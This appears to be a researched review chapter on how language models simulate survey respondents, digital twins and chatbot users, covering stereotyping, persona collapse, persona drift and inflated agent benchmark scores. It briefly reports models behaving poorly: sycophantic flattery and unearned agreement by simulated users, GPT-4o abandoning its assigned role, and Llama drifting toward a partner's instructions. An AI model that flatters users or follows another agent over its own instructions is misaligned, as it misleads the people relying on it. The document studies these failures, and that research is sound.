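*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) reports a similar effect on questions that do have a correct answer. The researchers simulated four classic studies, and recent models reproduced the known findings in three of them, including Milgram's experiment on obedience. The fourth study was about the wisdom of crowds. When people guess a quantity that few of them know, such as the melting point of aluminum, their guesses are scattered, but the median is often fairly close. With some models, including ChatGPT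 and GPT-4, the simulated participants tended to give the exact figure, which made the crowd more accurate than a real one would be.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai called this "hyper-accuracy distortion". It differs from unanimity about politics because the model has to leave out information it could supply, and a model that can supply more information could be worse at this.

### Two questions on abortion and immigration

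Li and colleagues gave models more detail about the people to imitate than Park, Schoenegger and Zhu did in their main runs. They used all 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion found among 6,475 respondents to the 2020 election study. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, all assistants, two questions from the study. One question offered five positions on abortion, and the other offered four policies toward unauthorized immigrants.

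They used the probability that the model gave each option instead of drawing answers at random. For each kind of person, they multiplied each option's probability by the share of real people who chose it, then added up the products. The total is the chance that a simulated person and a randomly chosen real person of that kind give the same answer.

This definition of accuracy, though natural, favors stock answers. If 60 percent of a group prefer one of two options, a model that reproduces this split will match a random member with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always gives the majority's answer will match with probability 0.60. Li and colleagues prove that always giving the most common answer gets the best possible score for any number of options.

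These are the average scores, weighted to reflect the population.

| Source of the answers | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's most common answer, every time | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| An exact copy of each group's answers | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.55 |

GPT-4 scored higher than a perfect simulation would have. Mathematically, a simulation can only do that if its answers are more concentrated than the real people's, so the high score is evidence that GPT-4's answers varied too little.

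On immigration, all four models scored 0.55. About 55 percent of respondents chose the most popular option, letting unauthorized immigrants stay and eventually become citizens if they meet certain requirements. The models were therefore probably giving that answer for nearly everyone, whatever their religion or education.

The models look worse if every group counts equally. GPT-4 then scores 0.55 on abortion, compared with 0.70 for an exact copy. But the figures weighted by group size are more informative, because groups have only about 16 respondents on average and a group with one member is always unanimous, which inflates the exact copy's score.

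The answers on abortion were less uniform, but they depended on how many facts the persona contained. Given no persona, or only sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that abortion should be the woman's choice, as half of the real respondents did. When Li and colleagues added religion to the personas and averaged over the whole population, the leading answer became that the law should permit abortion only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which only 23 percent of the real respondents had chosen.

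This cannot happen in a real survey, because splitting the respondents by religion and recombining them leaves the same respondents. Li and colleagues call this property structural consistency. Without it, a researcher can change the apparent majority by deciding how much to say about each simulated person.

The evidence covers only two questions, and the personas left out political party, which matters a great deal for both. All four models are also old now.

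### The groups that simulations represent worst

In a much more recent test, published on September 30, 2026, Pew Research Center checked whether simulated respondents, which it calls digital twins, could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The invented Democrats and Republicans above have both faults, although their overall percentage was correct. In Pew's test, the overall results were also poor.

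In May 2026, Pew Research Center summarized earlier studies as finding that AI estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Pew is not neutral, because it interviews people for its polls and considers this essential to measuring public opinion. But other researchers have reported problems similar to the large errors that Smith and colleagues found for Republicans and Black adults.

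Measured against Verasight's poll of 1,500 adults, these errors averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. Some smaller groups had even larger errors, including one of 30 points.

Part of this is noise in the human data. If about 180 of the 1,500 respondents were Black, as their share of the population suggests, the poll's margin of error for them is up to 7 points, which is too small to explain a 15-point error. For a group of 20 people, however, the margin is about 22 points, so the 30-point error is much weaker evidence about the model.

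Small groups are also where simulation would be most useful, because they are expensive to survey. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) tested whether language models could help with hard-to-reach groups and found that accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. On every issue they studied, the simulated opinions mostly followed stereotypes of the two parties. Both results would be expected if the model answers as a typical member of a category would, because on many questions a Black Republican differs from either the typical Black respondent or the typical Republican.

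### Popular answers or unpredictable errors

Li and colleagues consider two explanations for the uniformity. One is that the training text over-represents some people's opinions. The other, which they favor, is that training rewards a model for being right, and the best way to be right about a stranger is to guess the most common opinion. This is why their paper's title refers to *das Man*, the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in "they say".

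Their proof does not apply to all training, though. A base model is scored on the probability it gave to the token that came next, rather than on how often it guesses correctly. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true proportions. In the group split 60 to 40, a model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.60 has an average penalty of 0.67, whereas a model that gives it 0.99 averages 1.85. Learning to predict text should therefore not produce unanimity by itself, so post-training is the more likely cause.

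Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, disagree with the usual explanation that biased training text is the cause, but their results don't fit Li and colleagues' favored explanation very well either. They found strong bias and little variation on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from topic to topic, and the models did not consistently lean toward one social group. If the models always gave the most popular answer, they would overstate the majority every time, and their errors would be easy to predict.

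The answers to the abortion question support Boelaert and colleagues here, since two of the models settled on an answer that fewer than a quarter of people had chosen. Li and colleagues can reply that a model gives the answer it represents as most common, which may not be the most common answer among people. If so, the theory predicts that answers will be too uniform but not what they will be, which is little help to someone who wants to correct the results.

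Some of the unpredictability may also come from the prompts. Kennedy and colleagues changed overall estimates by ten points or more just by rearranging the facts about each respondent. A study that uses a single prompt could easily mistake an effect of that prompt for a bias on a particular topic.

Findings also conflict on the gaps between groups. Boelaert and colleagues found that simulated groups differ too little, and Pew found that they differ too much. Both could be right if the result depends on the topic and on what the prompt says about people. When a label such as "Republican" comes with a well-known set of opinions, a model may apply them to everyone with that label, which widens the gap. When no label in the prompt comes with such opinions, everyone may get the same answer, as seems to have happened with immigration when the personas did not mention party. Nobody seems to have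 tested this directly by asking the same questions with and without party in the prompt and measuring the variation within and between groups.

Pew's finding about Republicans and Black adults is easier to reconcile with an unpredictable bias, because a model can be worse at predicting Republicans' answers on most questions and still err to the left on some topics and to the right on others.

### Whether a newer model or a higher temperature helps

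Larger models did not fix the problem in Li and colleagues' work. The largest Llama had the same score on immigration as the smallest, despite having about 50 times as many parameters. There is less evidence on how much newer models' answers vary than on how accurate they are. In Verasight's *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding information about turnout and attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy. One configuration was off by 11.3 points on immigration attitudes.

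Li and colleagues found this uniformity in the model's probabilities before any temperature setting was applied, so it doesn't come only from how the software samples answers. Raising the temperature can flatten those probabilities and make the answers more varied, but it can't add information about who disagrees.

Suppose a model gives the majority's answer a probability of 95 percent in each of two groups, but the share of people who actually give that answer is 95 percent in the first group and only 60 percent in the second. Raising the temperature to about 7.3 would bring the model's probability for the second group down to 60 percent, but it would do the same for the first. Providers of commercial models typically do not allow temperatures above 2, at which the probability would still be 81 percent for both groups. Very high temperatures also make every other token more likely, including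 those that are not answers.

For digital twins, the added randomness does direct harm. Take the imaginary model that answered 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for the people who had answered 1 to 5, with a ratio of standard deviations of 0.63 and a correlation of 0.95. If one adds enough random noise to raise the variance from 0.8 to the human value of 2, the ratio becomes 1, but the correlation falls to 0.60, because the noise has nothing to do with the differences between the people. (This ignores the limits of the scale.)

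A silicon sample does not have to match individuals, so some randomness is fine as long as each group's answers come out in the right proportions. But the temperature that produces those proportions will differ between groups and questions, and finding it requires knowing how much the real people disagree.

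## How detailed profiles are reduced to stereotypes

A longer profile might help a model predict who disagrees with whom, which increasing the randomness of its output can't do. A few demographic facts reveal little about a person, so a model given only those facts may have to guess. Studies of digital twins test whether its guesses improve when it is given much more information about the person.

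Peng and colleagues tested this in a "mega-study" by 23 researchers. They built their twins from Twin-2K-500, in which each person's full profile is about 128,000 characters long. It covers 14 demographic facts, 279 personality questions and 85 questions on cognitive ability, as well as economic choices and classic psychology experiments. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the people profiled took part in 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

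To find out what the profile contributed, they also ran GPT-4.1 with only the 14 demographic facts, and with no profile at all.

| What GPT-4.1 had to go on | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the accuracy comes from GPT-4.1's general idea of how people answer. Adding hundreds of further answers to the demographic facts raises accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. It raises the correlation more, though 0.2 is still low. (The correlation without a profile is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.) On one outcome, about feeling a lack of control, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

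The twins also matched people poorly as a group. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, and Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of about ten real people would be roughly as close. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's.

Newer models did not improve the results when Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others. The best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0. A summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well.

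Language models are not the only cause of this. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, on the full profiles and up to 650 people's real answers to the question being predicted. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people's answers. So neither method could use the profiles to predict most of what people answered.

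A sensible guesser's answers would also vary less than the real ones. If you guess each person's expected answer, the standard deviation of your guesses divided by that of the real answers equals the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.29, good guesses vary only 29 percent as much as the answers do. Low variation is therefore not an error in a set of individual predictions, but it is an error if somebody treats those predictions as a sample of the public.

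### Five distortions

In a later version of their paper, Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. The first, insufficient individuation, means that twins answer too much like the model does without a profile. On average, the twins' answers differed from GPT-4.1's answers without a profile by 0.175 of the scale's full range, and from the answers of the people they imitated by 0.252.

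The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were only 0.132 away from the answers the model gave based on demographics alone. This closeness is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems. People's answers contain noise that no model can predict, so two sets of answers from one model will usually be closer to each other than to people's answers. Both sets also draw on the same 14 demographic facts, which the full profile includes. Better evidence is that the rest of the profile hardly improves accuracy.

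Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some people than for others. Here, they are more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Moderates may be easier to imitate because a twin that avoids extreme answers will give answers close to theirs.

Peng and colleagues also found ideological biases, some of which don't fit the left-right divide. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, but were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising.

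The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to pick the answer a good statistician would pick. They showed no default effect (people's tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a new experiment, but a strong one in a famous experiment. This looks like the recall problem again, since the famous result is in the training data.

### When more detail does help

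Park and colleagues got better results from their two-hour interviews. With demographic facts alone, Claude Opus 5.5 had done barely better on the General Social Survey than always guessing the most common answer. It matched 69.4 percent of people's answers with the interview, 69.3 percent with their other survey answers, and 72.8 percent with both, still below the test-retest figure of 79.5 percent.

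Park and colleagues also repeated the test for stereotyping. Simulations built from a short self-description agreed with a demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more than with the person. Simulations built from the interview and the survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more than with the demographic prediction.

The newer model may explain part of the difference from the mega-study, but the choice of questions probably explains more. Park and colleagues used people's survey answers to predict their answers to similar survey questions. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. On economic games played for real money, the extra material did not improve accuracy, and the correlation with people's choices fell from 0.56 with demographics alone to between 0.45 and 0.50. Several of the researchers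 have a financial interest in Simile, the startup based on this work, although they collected the data before the company existed.

A test on Taiwanese voters also suggests that the kind of detail the model gets matters. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a survey of 1,206 people taken after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave three open-weight models (models anyone can download) five demographic facts and 28 answers from each respondent, and had them predict the same person's answers to 14 other questions.

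| Method | Exact matches | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, every time | 46.6% | |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest on demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

Demographics added almost nothing here. The random forest, another method based on decision trees, gained nearly 12 points from the 28 answers after training on about 960 of the respondents. The best language model gained about half as much. It had no such training, but its prompt included the overall distribution of answers to each question, which is enough by itself to identify the most common answer.

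The models did best on the question of which party would most improve welfare, with 67 percent. They did worst on where people placed themselves between independence and unification with China, with 23 percent against the random forest's 56 percent. The random forest's answers also varied too little, which fits the point about sensible guessing. Ku and colleagues conclude that the loss of variation isn't purely a fault of language models. They are probably right, though including the distributions in the prompt may have improved the models' figures.

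### Persona collapse

All these studies compare simulated people with real ones question by question. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, instead look at the shape of the whole simulated population. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. Eight models answered a 44-question personality test as each persona. Personas that differed in many ways ended up answering alike, which Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse.

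Xiao and colleagues treat each respondent's 44 answers as a point in 44-dimensional space, so a population forms a cloud of points. They use three measures to compare each model's cloud with that of the 2,058 participants in Twin-2K-500.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person near them:

Coverage = (1/N) × Σⱼ [dⱼ ≤ rⱼ]

Here N is the number of real people, dⱼ is the distance from person j to the nearest simulated person, and rⱼ is the distance from person j to the k-th nearest other real person, for some fixed k. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

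Uniformity measures how much the simulated people clump together. It compares the distance from random points in the space to the nearest simulated person with the distances between simulated people. A random scatter of simulated people scores about 0.5, and tight clumps separated by empty space score close to 1.

Complexity estimates how many independent ways neighbors can differ. Doubling the radius of a circle around a point takes in about twice as many neighbors if the points lie along a line and about four times as many if they fill a flat surface, so the rate of growth indicates the number of dimensions. A population can have good coverage and low complexity, just as a long string can pass near every point in a room even though it is one-dimensional.

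| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Fidelity to assigned traits | Gap between "high" and "low" personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
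| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER 32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

In seven of the eight models, the simulated people cluster more tightly than real people do and have at most about half the human complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her's simulated people look varied, but almost none are close to a real person, and their answers mostly didn't reflect their assigned traits. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose only slightly.

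Some of the missing coverage may come from the choice of personas, since they came from all over the world and the real participants were all American. But when Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B the profiles of the Twin-2K-500 participants themselves, its answers still formed separate clusters on a map where the human answers spread out evenly.

In the last two columns of the table, the models with the highest fidelity to the assigned traits produce the most polarized populations. Fidelity is the rank correlation between a persona's assigned level of a trait and its test score, so it depends only on order. With three equally large groups and no tied scores, the highest possible value is about 0.94. A model reaches it only if every "high" persona outscores every "neutral" one and every "neutral" one outscores every "low" one. The easy way to achieve this ordering is to push the "high" and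 "low" groups to opposite ends of the scale and have all personas within a group answer alike.

Both habits increase the values in the last column, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If "high" personas average 4.7 and "low" ones 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group, d is 3.4 / 0.25 = 13.6, close to the figure for Qwen3 32B.

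Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with a typical human range of 0.1 to 0.5, which is too harsh because that range comes from groups that weren't selected for the trait. If real people were sorted by their score on a trait, and the scores were normally distributed, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a d of about 4. The models with fidelity above 0.9 have gaps roughly two to three times that size, so they do exaggerate, but by much less than the comparison with 0.1 to 0.5 implies.

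Training models to play characters reduced their coverage. Llama 3.1 8B had a coverage of 0.47, but CoSER-Llama, the same model with further training on literary characters, had 0.16, and 84 percent of its answers to the personality test were 3. The same kind of training cut the coverage of Qwen3 32B from 0.64 to 0.56, and HER 32B, which adds reinforcement learning, scored 0.38. This doesn't show that all further training narrows a population, since fictional characters aren't survey respondents, and Park and colleagues reduced most distortions by training a model on real people's answers.

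How far a model collapses also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama gave the most uniform answers on personality but the widest range of answers on moral questions. The models' free-form self-introductions included their assigned gender 89 percent of the time and their country 86 percent, but their age only 30 percent and their social class 23 percent. The eight models tested did not include the large commercial ones, so it is unclear how far these results apply to those.

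### Opinions that fit together too neatly

When a model relies on a few labels, it also distorts the correlations between opinions. In the invented question, 70 percent of real Democrats and 40 percent of real Republicans say yes, compared with 100 and 10 percent of simulated ones. Suppose a second question has the same percentages, and that people's answers to the two questions are unrelated within each party. When the parties are combined, the correlation between the two answers is 0.09 for the real people and 0.82 for the simulated ones. The simulated public seems to have a tightly organized ideology only because nearly everyone gives their party's usual answer.

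Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found this pattern in 28 models. They compared simulated respondents with participants in the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured how much of the variation in answers a single underlying dimension, such as left versus right, could explain and, more broadly, how strongly all the answers depended on each other. The simulated opinions were substantially more tightly linked than people's. Holding demographic traits constant weakened the links far more among the simulated respondents than among people, as one would expect if the demographic labels were producing the links.

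Park and colleagues measured the same distortion in Claude Opus 5.5. A single dimension accounted for 14 percent of the variation in people's answers but 43 percent in simulations based on demographic facts. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 in people and 0.57 in those simulations. Adding the interviews and survey answers to the profiles lowered the simulations' figures to 24 percent and 0.38, which removed more than half of the excess over people's figures.

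Models can reduce a profile to a stereotype based on nationality, as they can with political party. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared two open-weight models with the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The models picked up some differences between countries but almost none between individuals. Averaging the survey results of neighboring countries predicted a country's answers better than the models did.

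### Speaking about a group instead of as a member

Multiple-choice questions can hide stereotyped wording. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in America today. They collected answers from 3,200 people and four models from 2023, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

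For some identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote. On the question about life in America, this held in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, brought up not being able to see images of crowds at the border when asked about immigration. (It's hard to imagine many blind people starting there.)

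Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because writers seldom state their own race or disability when writing about something else, so text that contains the label "a blind person" is often by somebody else. In line with this, prompts with names common among Black Americans often produced answers closer to what Black participants wrote than prompts with the explicit racial label did.

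The models also flattened the groups, giving less varied answers than people did for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, its answers became nonsensical before they became as varied as people's.

These four models are long out of date, but *A Tale of Two Identities* found a related fault in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. It compared 1,512 personas from these three models with people's own writing and found that the models overemphasized racial markers and culturally coded language. People asked which simulations look realistic may miss such errors. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones.

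### Why a political label can matter too much or not at all

One result in *The Chameleon's Limit* seems to contradict the rest. A persona's politics explained almost none of the variation in moral answers, at most 0.5 percent in any of the eight models. If the 1,144 personas fell into five political categories, chance alone would produce about 4 / 1,143, or 0.35 percent. By contrast, Pew found exaggerated differences between groups, and Park and colleagues found that simulated attitudes follow ideology about twice as closely as people's do.

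The moral questions probably explain most of this. Xiao and colleagues took them from *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which used 131 disputes about relationships from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they or the others involved were to blame. There is no well-known Republican position on most family quarrels, so a model has no stereotype to apply.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*. They gave seven open-weight models personas such as "right-wing" or "elderly" and measured the models' values in two ways. One was a standard questionnaire, whose items make it fairly obvious which value they measure. The other was the probability the models assigned to various replies to realistic requests for advice or conversation. These replies reflect the same values less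 openly.

On the questionnaires, the personas mostly shifted the answers in the same direction as real group differences, but about three times as far (around 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 in people). On the realistic scenarios, they shifted the answers by 0.37 standard deviations, but the direction matched the human one in only 40 of 80 comparisons, as expected by chance. The models could usually identify which value or trait a questionnaire item measured, but almost never could for a scenario.

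So a label seems to have a large effect when the question makes clear which answer goes with the label, and little or no consistent effect otherwise.

Liu and colleagues did find that ideology was among the strongest influences on the same 131 disputes, with authoritarian-right personas blaming the author most. Two features of their study make this less of a conflict than it seems. Their personas had six attributes instead of 26, so politics had fewer other attributes to compete with. They also tested whether the groups' averages differed, and with 500 personas answering 131 questions, even a difference that explains a tiny share of the variation can be statistically significant.

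It is also possible that real conservatives and liberals don't disagree much about who was rude to whom, in which case the models' answers should not depend much on politics here. Xiao and colleagues had no breakdown by party of human answers to the disputes, so they could not check this.

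## Falling back into the assistant's manner in conversation

A survey question needs only one reply, but a user simulator has to write the human side of a whole conversation. Most simulators are assistants with a persona prompt, so their developers trained them to write the assistant's side. As a result, the simulated customer typically writes in full sentences, thanks the agent repeatedly and keeps the conversation going too long.

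### Why assistants make poor users

People typing to a chatbot tend to make as little effort as they can. They leave out details, add them when the answer turns out wrong, misspell things, and leave once they have what they want. Post-training rewards complete, tidy and agreeable replies, which are nearly the opposite. Asking the model to play the user in a persona prompt doesn't undo that training.

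In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how easily the role slips. A user asked a multiple-choice question, such as what the monster that Beauty loved is called. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A simulator that keeps to its role should not start solving the question, but GPT-4o tried to answer in 61 percent of 2,000 conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker assistant, did so in only 20 percent. (No people took this test, and some of them would surely have guessed "beast" too.)

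### How a persona fades

A role can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French." At each round they swapped in a test question to see whether the model still followed its instruction. It did so less and less, and gradually began to follow its partner's instruction.

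One suspected cause of this drift is the attention mechanism, which computes each new token from a weighted mix of all earlier tokens. The weights add up to one, so as a conversation grows, less weight can be left for the instructions at the start. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the instructions' share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped each time its partner spoke. This doesn't prove that lost attention causes the drift, but artificially boosting attention to the instructions did help.

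Newer models also drift back toward their default manner. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The models drifted out of character in both, but faster when the user made requests. Their personality scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the model with a persona from the model without one had fallen by 41 percent. Larger models still drifted, but less.

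These conversations were longer than 99.99 percent of those in a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and a vampire persona differs from a typical survey respondent. The size of the effect in ordinary use is therefore uncertain.

A model with no persona can also drift away from the assistant's manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used GPT-5 to play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Qwen 3 32B, and tracked Qwen's activations along a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. Qwen stayed close to the assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far away when the user talked about emotional problems or whether AI is self-aware.

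Both results would make sense if a model drifts toward whichever character suits the subject, such as an assistant for a recipe request and some other character for a talk about machine consciousness. This is only a guess, because the two studies measured different things. If it is right, simulated customers would tend to slip into the assistant's manner, since nearly all their conversations are practical.

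*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses another possibility, that without a human partner a model's character settles into whatever training reinforced most. A simulated user talking to an assistant has no human partner. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when a persona is no longer in the system prompt, the standing instructions that models learn to prioritize, but remains in the conversation. It distinguishes between having the persona in the text and acting it out, because a model could do the first without the second.

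### Simulated users beside real ones

Three studies from 2026 directly compared simulated users with people. Two used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline passengers and online shoppers. Normally a language model plays the customer by following a written brief, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o also played the simulated customers.

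In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States act out all 165 airline and retail tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied open conversation rather than customer service. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four versions of Meta's Llama about their values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing and anything else they liked. GPT-4o then had the same kinds of conversation while playing each person, based on that person's demographic details and self-description. Another model scored the users' messages on several traits from 1 to 10.

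| | Study | GPT-4o as the user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a politeness marker | Seshadri and colleagues | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| Turns with a question | Seshadri and colleagues | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Turns with a politeness marker | Zhou and colleagues | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Turns of three words or fewer | Zhou and colleagues | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | Zhou and colleagues | 14.6% | 7.3% |
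| Sycophancy (1 to 10) | Kirk and colleagues | 3.41 | 1.18 |
| Naturalness (1 to 10) | Kirk and colleagues | 2.27 | 7.28 |
| Reciting the persona (1 to 10) | Kirk and colleagues | 3.62 | 1.36 |

Sycophancy here means excessive praise and unearned agreement. A score of 3.41 isn't extreme, but 90 percent of the human scores were 1.

Simulated customers also volunteer too much. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the customer, began with "Sure!", gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern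 in about 4,000 conversations about travel, recipes, gifts and learning skills. Except when choosing gifts, simulated users were more likely than people to ask for a complete plan at once rather than work step by step.

Wordiness is a less consistent fault. In "Lost in Simulation", the simulated customers averaged 13.4 words per turn, within the range of 11 to 15 for the different groups of people.

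All the figures in the table come from GPT-4o, now an old model, but newer models are not clearly better. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100, on which people score 92.7 when compared with other people. GPT-4o scored 71.2, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, playing the user, wrote 659 when told to be "a human user". Giving it a persona made to fit the task raised that to 2,102.

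Drift is probably not the main cause of these differences, because some appear immediately. In PRISM-X, even in their opening message, simulated users tried harder than people to befriend the chatbot. Their sycophancy jumped after the chatbot's first reply, which gave them something to agree with, and then kept rising.

### What this does to tests of AI agents

An agent looks more capable when the simulated customer is easy to deal with. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8 percent. The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, and its success rate was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

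The average gap was smaller in their comparison with people. The agent succeeded 50.0 percent of the time with simulated customers and 45.2 percent with Americans. But they had picked the 18 tasks by running each one five times with simulated customers and taking three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five, so the simulated average had to be 50 percent. The differences at each level are more informative. The agent succeeded with 39 percent of people on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, and with 31 percent on tasks where it had failed all five.

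Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation overestimates agents on moderately difficult tasks and underestimates them on the hardest. The evidence for the underestimate is weaker than it looks. An agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so the agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. And since a success rate can't be lower than zero, any success with a person on these tasks counted as an underestimate. Chance failures of this kind don't explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent on the moderate tasks, although that result comes from only three tasks.

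Some of the gap may also come from the human participants. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62 percent of the human failures, compared with 40 percent of the simulated ones. An agent might do better with real customers, who also make mistakes but know which keyboard they want, than with paid participants, who have to remember it from a brief. The automatic check is also strict. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people thought the agent had succeeded in 71 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures.

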